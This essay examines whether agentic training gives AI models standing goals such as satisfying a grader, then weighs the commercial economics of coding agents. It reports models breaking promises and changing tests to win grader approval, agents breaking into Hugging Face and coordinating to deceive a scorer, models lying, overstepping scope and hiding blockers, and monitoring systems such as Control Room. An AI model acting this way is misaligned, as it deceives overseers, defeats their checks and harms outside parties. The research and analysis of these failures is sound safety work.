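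In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The researchers tested early and late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve abilities and included no safety training.

| Promises broken | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of the odds |
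|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The last column shows the odds of breaking the promise in one condition divided by the odds in the other. For the late checkpoint, these odds are 87 to 13 (about 6.7) and 9 to 91 (about 0.1). Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds ratio in their coding comparisons because a percentage near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to that limit.

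The late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply determined to finish the task. It was not following OpenAI's leadership either, since leadership wanted the opposite of the grader each time. Its behavior also changed too much with its beliefs to be a fixed habit of breaking promises. In a similar test about falsifying reports, the late checkpoint again responded much more than the early one did to what the grader supposedly preferred.

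Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the training run. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other authorities. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, the differences in those conflicts should have grown as well. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some other tasks.

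Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open-weight models on coding tasks that a model could pass by changing the tests, and both learned to do so. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned changing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models more than how to change tests. But it rewarded cheating, which developers normally try to prevent, so ordinary agentic training may have a smaller effect.

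These results are good evidence that training on outcomes can produce something like a standing goal of satisfying the grader. The tendency is in the weights, appears in several tasks without being prompted, and grows with training. A disposition to get every task counted as complete normally looks like following instructions. It becomes visible here because the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

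Reward-seeking may still be narrower than a standing goal. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They allow that the same model might think about graders when coding but only about pleasing the user in conversation. They also do not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents might also have changed the models unintentionally. To check their method, the researchers trained models to please a particular authority and tested whether the method could identify it. It mostly did, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The changes between checkpoints are therefore more reliable than the absolute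 level at any one of them.

### Plans inside the model

The probes that Arghal and colleagues used on GPT-OSS-20B give a rough idea of how much the model planned in its mazes. Using the model's internal activity just after it had reasoned, a probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Predictions of longer plans were most accurate with activity from before the reasoning, but even these got all of the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but still only a faint sign of a plan.

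The internal map explains some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe recovered. In those cases the model may have been aiming for the goal with a bad map. However, Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by replacing parts of its internal activity across all layers at once, so the study does not establish which representations, if any, cause the choices.

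A plan of this kind need not serve a standing goal. A model writing a rhyming couplet might choose the last word of a line before the words that lead up to it. It is then planning toward an outcome it represents, but that aim lasts only until the line is finished. The maze plan likewise serves only a task goal. To find a standing goal, a researcher would have to identify a representation of an outcome that stays the same across unrelated prompts, and show that changing the representation changes what the model does.

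Another of Arghal and colleagues' tests, the two-path maze, hints at a persistent tendency in the model. The maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association is in the weights and persists even when the prompt gives it no purpose. It could be a habit rather than a goal, though, and it might come from ordinary text rather than agentic training.

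Anthropic's work on its own models comes closer to the test for a standing goal. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, and that the distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is causal evidence that the representation mattered. But these training environments did have a grader, so the result does not show that the model would keep trying to please one elsewhere.

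### Holding on to a goal over a long task

If models had strong goals of their own, these might show during long tasks, when models have time to drift from their instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents departed from their instructed goal when the environment contained competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to an end. The method works for records of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something pushed them towards another goal.

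More recent agents seem better at keeping to an assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent models mostly kept to this goal despite pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained a record of a weaker agent drifting from the goal, they often drifted too.

The stronger adherence to the assigned goal is consistent with Soares's expectation that more capable systems will return to their targets more reliably, but it doesn't show whether agentic training was responsible. The inherited drift is harder to reconcile with a strong standing goal, because a model with one should be less likely to adopt whatever goal it finds in the record. This drift also matters for multi-agent systems, where one agent's lapse can enter another's context.

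### Failing at random

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at Anthropic itself offer the main contrary evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave erratically. They ran each model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

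Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. If a model passes a coding task's single test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. Across many such tasks, incoherence is the chance that the model would pass if a randomly chosen failed run were repeated.

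Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty does not fully explain this, because on the same coding task, runs with more actions than usual were more incoherent than runs with fewer, though their scores were similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent or slightly more so.

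In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

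This is a good reason not to see a hidden goal behind every failure of a long-running agent. But inconsistent results do not rule out a consistent goal. A model whose goal is to pass its tests might try a different cheat each time and fail in different ways. Conversely, a model that always fails because it lacks some skill would count as perfectly coherent, even though it has no wrong goal.

A standing goal of scoring well would also be very hard to detect on these tasks, because the score measured what the developers wanted. The researchers say their tasks had no meaningful mismatch between the score and the developers' aims, and they worry that when a training objective is flawed, the flaw will dominate the remaining error as models improve. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Højmark and colleagues. If keeping the promise counts as the right result, a model that breaks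 it in 87% of runs has an incoherence of only 13%. Such a failure is systematic, and it appeared where Højmark and colleagues made the grader's criteria conflict with what the developer wanted.

### Agents with impossible tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Each agent had to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, which put the agents in a position much like that of a model given a bug it cannot fix and a test file it can edit.

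The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to pass anyway, and worked out how to produce the proof without solving the task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of each run and reject proof obtained the wrong way, so they set out to deceive it and looked to Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked.

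The agents put enormous effort into satisfying a grader they believed was there, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

The Decoder had reported OpenAI's initial account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions. After reading the transcripts and messages, METR judged that the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR's judgment changes what the incident suggests about the agents' goals. Stolen solutions might have helped with the assigned work, but fooling the scorer could only help an agent appear to have done it.

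One explanation is that training had given the agents a drive to score well. An agent whose only goal was the assigned exploit should have stopped, or reported a faulty task, once it concluded that the exploit was impossible. These agents kept working toward what they thought the scorer would accept, much as the late o3 checkpoint worked toward what it thought the grader rewarded. When their reasoning mentioned tampering with their own records, they always aimed to trick the automated scorer rather than people.

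A drive to raise their own scores does not easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But these agents often had little to lose. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and reminded at least one agent that its own run could no longer succeed. Helping the group hardly lowered such an agent's score, but did not raise it either.

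Another explanation is that the task supplied the goal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the incident to show how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives they are assigned. An evaluation is a task with a score, so an agent might reasonably understand its job as getting a pass, and the goal would lapse when the run ended. But METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment. If the task supplied the goal, they must have replaced "exploit this weakness" with "get a pass". Training that rewarded passes is an obvious possible explanation for the replacement, and if it is correct, the task only triggered a tendency that was already in the weights.

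The agents may also have been imitating people. On finding the message board, one reasoned "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others assigned work and urged each other to honour commitments. METR attributes their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". People often write about groups that behave like this, so imitation explains the cooperation better than a drive for individual scores. It explains the fixation on the scorer less well, although people also write a lot about cheating in tests.

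The message board could also have spread the objective. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on it quickly joined the attack. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that an agent may adopt a goal after reading a long record of others working towards it. If that happened here, the 700 participants are not independent evidence of a trained drive, because a few persistent agents could have set the direction for the rest.

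Training on outcomes may have made passing the test very important to some agents, while imitation and the shared messages turned their efforts into a collective project. This combined explanation fits the facts better than any single one, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The researchers also could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI describes that model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and says the models in the test lacked the system prompts and safeguards of its products. The incident may therefore be a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would act this way.

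OpenAI could test these explanations by giving the same impossible tasks to an early and a late checkpoint of the model, in the same scaffold and with no other agents present. In half the runs, the prompt would say that nobody will score the result. If training produced a drive to score well, the late checkpoint should try to fool a scorer more often than the early one, and might look for a scorer even when told there is none. If the task supplied the goal, both checkpoints should stop trying to fool a scorer when the prompt removes the score. If the agents were mostly imitating people, the two checkpoints should behave alike, and an agent on its own should be much less inclined to cheat than one surrounded by agents already cheating.

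## Which layer earns the money, and what autonomy costs

Most agents on sale combine a trained model with a scaffold, so revenue alone cannot show whether customers are paying for the model or the scaffold. A company could double its sales of coding agents by training the model better or by writing a better scaffold. Revenue is even weaker evidence about goals, because buyers see only the agent's work.

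AI Impacts' reference page *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* answers the question in one sentence, which states without evidence that "preference-seeking" systems are likely to be more desirable commercially than tools. The decisions of particular firms are more informative, especially when a firm that owned one layer paid to get the other.

### A scaffold maker that trained its own model

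Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, first ran on other companies' models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, describes it as one of OpenAI's very first users, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor later trained its own Composer models. By August 2026 it was selling them alongside models from Anthropic, Google and others, according to PC-Tablet's *OpenAI Cuts Model Access for Coding App Cursor Following SpaceX Acquisition*.

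If the training claim is right, a successful scaffold firm will end up paying for agentic training, as Cursor did. But Cursor may have done so to save money. Suppose a company has a million subscribers and pays a supplier $15 a month for each of them. Running its own model for $5 each would save $10 million a month, so a model that cost $50 million to train would pay for itself in five months, even if it were no better than the supplier's.

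Even a model built to save money has to be good enough that customers don't pick a competitor's model from the same menu. Cursor used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to reach that quality, which is decent evidence that a scaffold firm needs such training if it wants its own model. It doesn't show that every scaffold firm needs its own model, because a firm can rent another company's.

The layer around a rented model can be worth a great deal. SpaceX, which already owned the model developer xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, in a deal that closed in August 2026. At the time, Anthropic's Claude models powered a large share of Cursor's usage, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. But the price also covered Cursor's customers, Composer and whatever the company had learned from watching developers work. SpaceX also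 wanted to combine Cursor with its own computing power and models, so it may have valued the product more highly than a buyer with no models would have.

### The cut-off that did not happen

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. One reason, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, was that Elon Musk had admitted in court that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation.

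The threat was smaller than it sounds. Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic. IBTimes Australia reported that developers could have kept using them in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. Anthropic, meanwhile, promised Cursor more computing power for Claude.

OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had said it would withhold. The companies haven't disclosed the price, and OpenAI hasn't explained the reversal. Clubic cites unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares.

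The outcome suggests that neither the model maker nor the product maker could dictate terms to the other, since Cursor had other models to sell and OpenAI had other ways to reach programmers. But the quarrel was mostly about trust between two companies with a long feud, so it is weak evidence about what competition generally requires.

*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. Records of a capable agent at work are good training material for competitors, so selling access to an agent can give them part of what its developer paid for in training. If this is common, firms may still need agentically trained models to compete, but some will train theirs to imitate a competitor's agent, without ever rewarding the model's own attempts.

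### Who gets paid when an agent runs

Model developers also sell complete agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) follows a software company that used both Cursor and Claude Code. Claude Code soon became the main tool, and the company dropped Cursor in February 2026. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while each developer's output of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rose about 1.7 times. Its Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose from less than $2 to about $19.

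Cursor can run Claude models too, so some developers may have changed scaffolds without changing models. In that case Anthropic gained the customer through its scaffold. The study does not record which models people used or why the company dropped Cursor, and one company is weak evidence. But the case shows how a model developer can take customers from a firm that resells its models. That risk gives the reseller another reason to train its own.

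Per-token pricing also makes revenue a poor guide to what each layer contributes. OpenAI charges outside programmers $8 for every million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 for every million it writes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A scaffold that wastes tokens therefore earns more for the model's owner. In Dan and colleagues' tests, a provider would have earned up to twice as much from Kimi K3 in one scaffold as in another, for almost the same success rate.

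### Paying for practice

What developers buy to improve their agents is more direct evidence for the training claim. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement-learning environments, which teach AI models tasks such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who writes of billions of dollars being spent on having doctors and other experts write questions, example answers and reasoning.

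Developers probably wouldn't pay for these environments if a scaffold around a model that hadn't trained in them worked as well. But much of the "billions" buys examples for a model to imitate, and an example answer to a medical question need not involve any action. The total therefore doesn't measure spending on agentic training. A developer that already has the tasks can run reinforcement learning fairly cheaply, as Xiaomi did for $2.6 million.

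Patel thinks the spending shows that the models lack the human ability to pick up most of a job while doing it, without first rehearsing every piece of software they might use. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job and each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

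Developers' purchases of training environments are almost the only commercial evidence that bears on the cognition claim, and they count slightly against it. If developers have to train a model on each kind of task separately, they may be selling large collections of habits. A system that could represent an unfamiliar outcome and work out how to reach it should need less practice on each task. However, a system that plans also needs to learn how Excel works, and a commenter on Patel's essay suggests that enough varied environments might produce general agents that can handle new situations. Developers would buy the same environments whether they were training habits or general agents.

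Patel also doubts that any firm will dominate the market by learning from its own customers. The first thousand agents working as consultants would learn a lot, he says, and the next thousand less. Earlier advantages of this kind have done little to reduce competition between developers, and the leaders keep changing places. If he is right, firms will still feel pressure to train, but training will give them only a temporary lead.

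### More code, not many more releases

Software is a good test of Gwern's claim that human approval limits the gains from AI, because a code change passes through several stages before anyone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what happened next.

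The study measures coding activity in commits, which are saved bundles of changes. Autocomplete tools, which finish a line as the programmer types, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer, brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on a task alone brought it to 180%. But with all three kinds of tool, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

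Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating each stage as a mixture of the material arriving from the stage before and the human effort added to it. A simplified version with one stage is

$$Y = \big(\alpha x^{\rho} + 1 - \alpha\big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here x is the factor by which the amount of code grows while human effort stays the same, Y is the factor by which finished output grows, and α is the weight of the code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If α is one half, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and producing ten times as much code raises it by 26%, after which more code adds almost nothing.

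Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity and with the same weight, a tenfold improvement would raise output by 82%. So the human stages in this study seem to hold output back more than they would under Amdahl's law.

Agents that work alone have added very little to finished software so far. Completion tools raised releases by 10% and interactive agents raised them by 20%, which accounts for nearly all of the 30% increase. Going from interactive agents to agents that work alone raised commits by only about 17%. These agents are also the newest tools, and Gwern could reply that their value will appear once firms stop making people check the results.

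That reply works only if reviewers are the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Dropping the reviewer would not help with either problem. But these data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where finding an audience matters much less.

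### One company and its reviewers

He and colleagues studied what happened to reviewers at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. The company placed no limits on their use of AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

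AI was probably responsible for only part of this increase. When the researchers compared developers' changes with those of colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI caused a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience with the tools. They also call the company an unusually favourable case.

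The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company mostly solved this by using AI to review the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

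The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went through without a human reviewer. Gwern's argument predicts this when approval becomes the slowest part of the work.

At the company, a developer was still responsible for each pull request and may have read the code before submitting it. The pressure also came from a manager's target rather than directly from a competitor, although many firms set such targets because they fear falling behind.

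Less human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written changes. But these measures miss defects nobody has found yet, and the study did not measure whether customers got anything more for the money. The gains were concentrated in newer code. In projects begun before 2022, output rose by about 12% with AI adoption, an increase that could have been due to chance.

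Large firms seem to be adopting agents faster than they are earning money from them. McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. That share wouldn't rise if the effect grew only at firms that already had one. Still, the figures fit Demirer and colleagues' results better than the idea that agents quickly pay for themselves.

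### The agent that OpenAI held back

The costs of autonomy became visible in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. People had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at doing tasks without human help, but in internal tests it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

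Both faults reduce what a customer gains from autonomy. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs a day and runs into trouble on 5 of them, and checking a job takes 10 minutes. If the agent reliably reports trouble, its user can check just those 5 jobs in 50 minutes. If it sometimes hides trouble, the user has to check all 100, which takes almost 17 hours. An agent that works well alone but doesn't reliably report trouble can take up more of its user's time than a weaker agent that does.

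So a market limit is plausible, but this case doesn't demonstrate one, because OpenAI never offered the model to customers. Some might have bought it anyway, particularly if the harm fell on other people, as we would expect from Grace's argument about side effects. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards. The company had also just been through the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI seems to have made the decision for safety reasons, though it also had commercial reasons to make it.

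The delay was short for the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, and that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

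It is less clear that OpenAI solved the underlying problem. The company had described the original GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had given this fault as one reason for holding back the model's predecessor, but released GPT-6.2 Astra with more of it.

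The similar test scores may also be less reassuring than they look, because the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a model that only matches the last one's scores has probably got worse. That inference seems reasonable but is hard to check, because nobody knows how much the scores are distorted.

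### Paying to keep agents under control

Restrictions on the released model are another drawback. In OpenAI's own tests on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because of such results, OpenAI tightened the limits on what the model will help with. It admits that this blocks some legitimate security research and makes the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work, according to Infobae.

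Before expanding its own use of the new Astra, OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. This safeguard is in the surrounding software, and it lets a firm use an autonomous agent without having a person approve each step. It may therefore make deployment easier, even though it costs money. Good monitoring could let the agent do more, unlike the restrictions on security work, which reduce what it can do.

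Costs like these have not stopped the adoption of agents, but they slow it and affect which agents firms sell. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and made it available to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers on several paid plans.

### How strongly sales support each claim

The commercial record strongly supports the deployment claim for programming. Companies pay for software that acts, and at least one of them let a growing share of its code through without human review when reviewers could not keep up. The record gives much weaker support to the broader claim that autonomy is already very profitable, because few of the gains reach finished products.

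The training claim has moderate support. Developers keep buying practice tasks, and a firm with one of the most popular scaffolds trained its own model. But there is no record of a competitor that put a first-rate scaffold around an equally strong model without agentic training, offered it to the same customers and lost. AutoGPT came closest in 2023, but it ran on GPT-4, a much weaker model than those on sale today.

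Sales provide almost no evidence for the cognition claim. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, and would have had the same reasons whether the model overstepped from habit or in pursuit of a goal. Customers can likewise refuse to pay for an agent that hides its failures, but if two agents do the same work and give the same reports, buyers have no reason to pay more for the one that plans.
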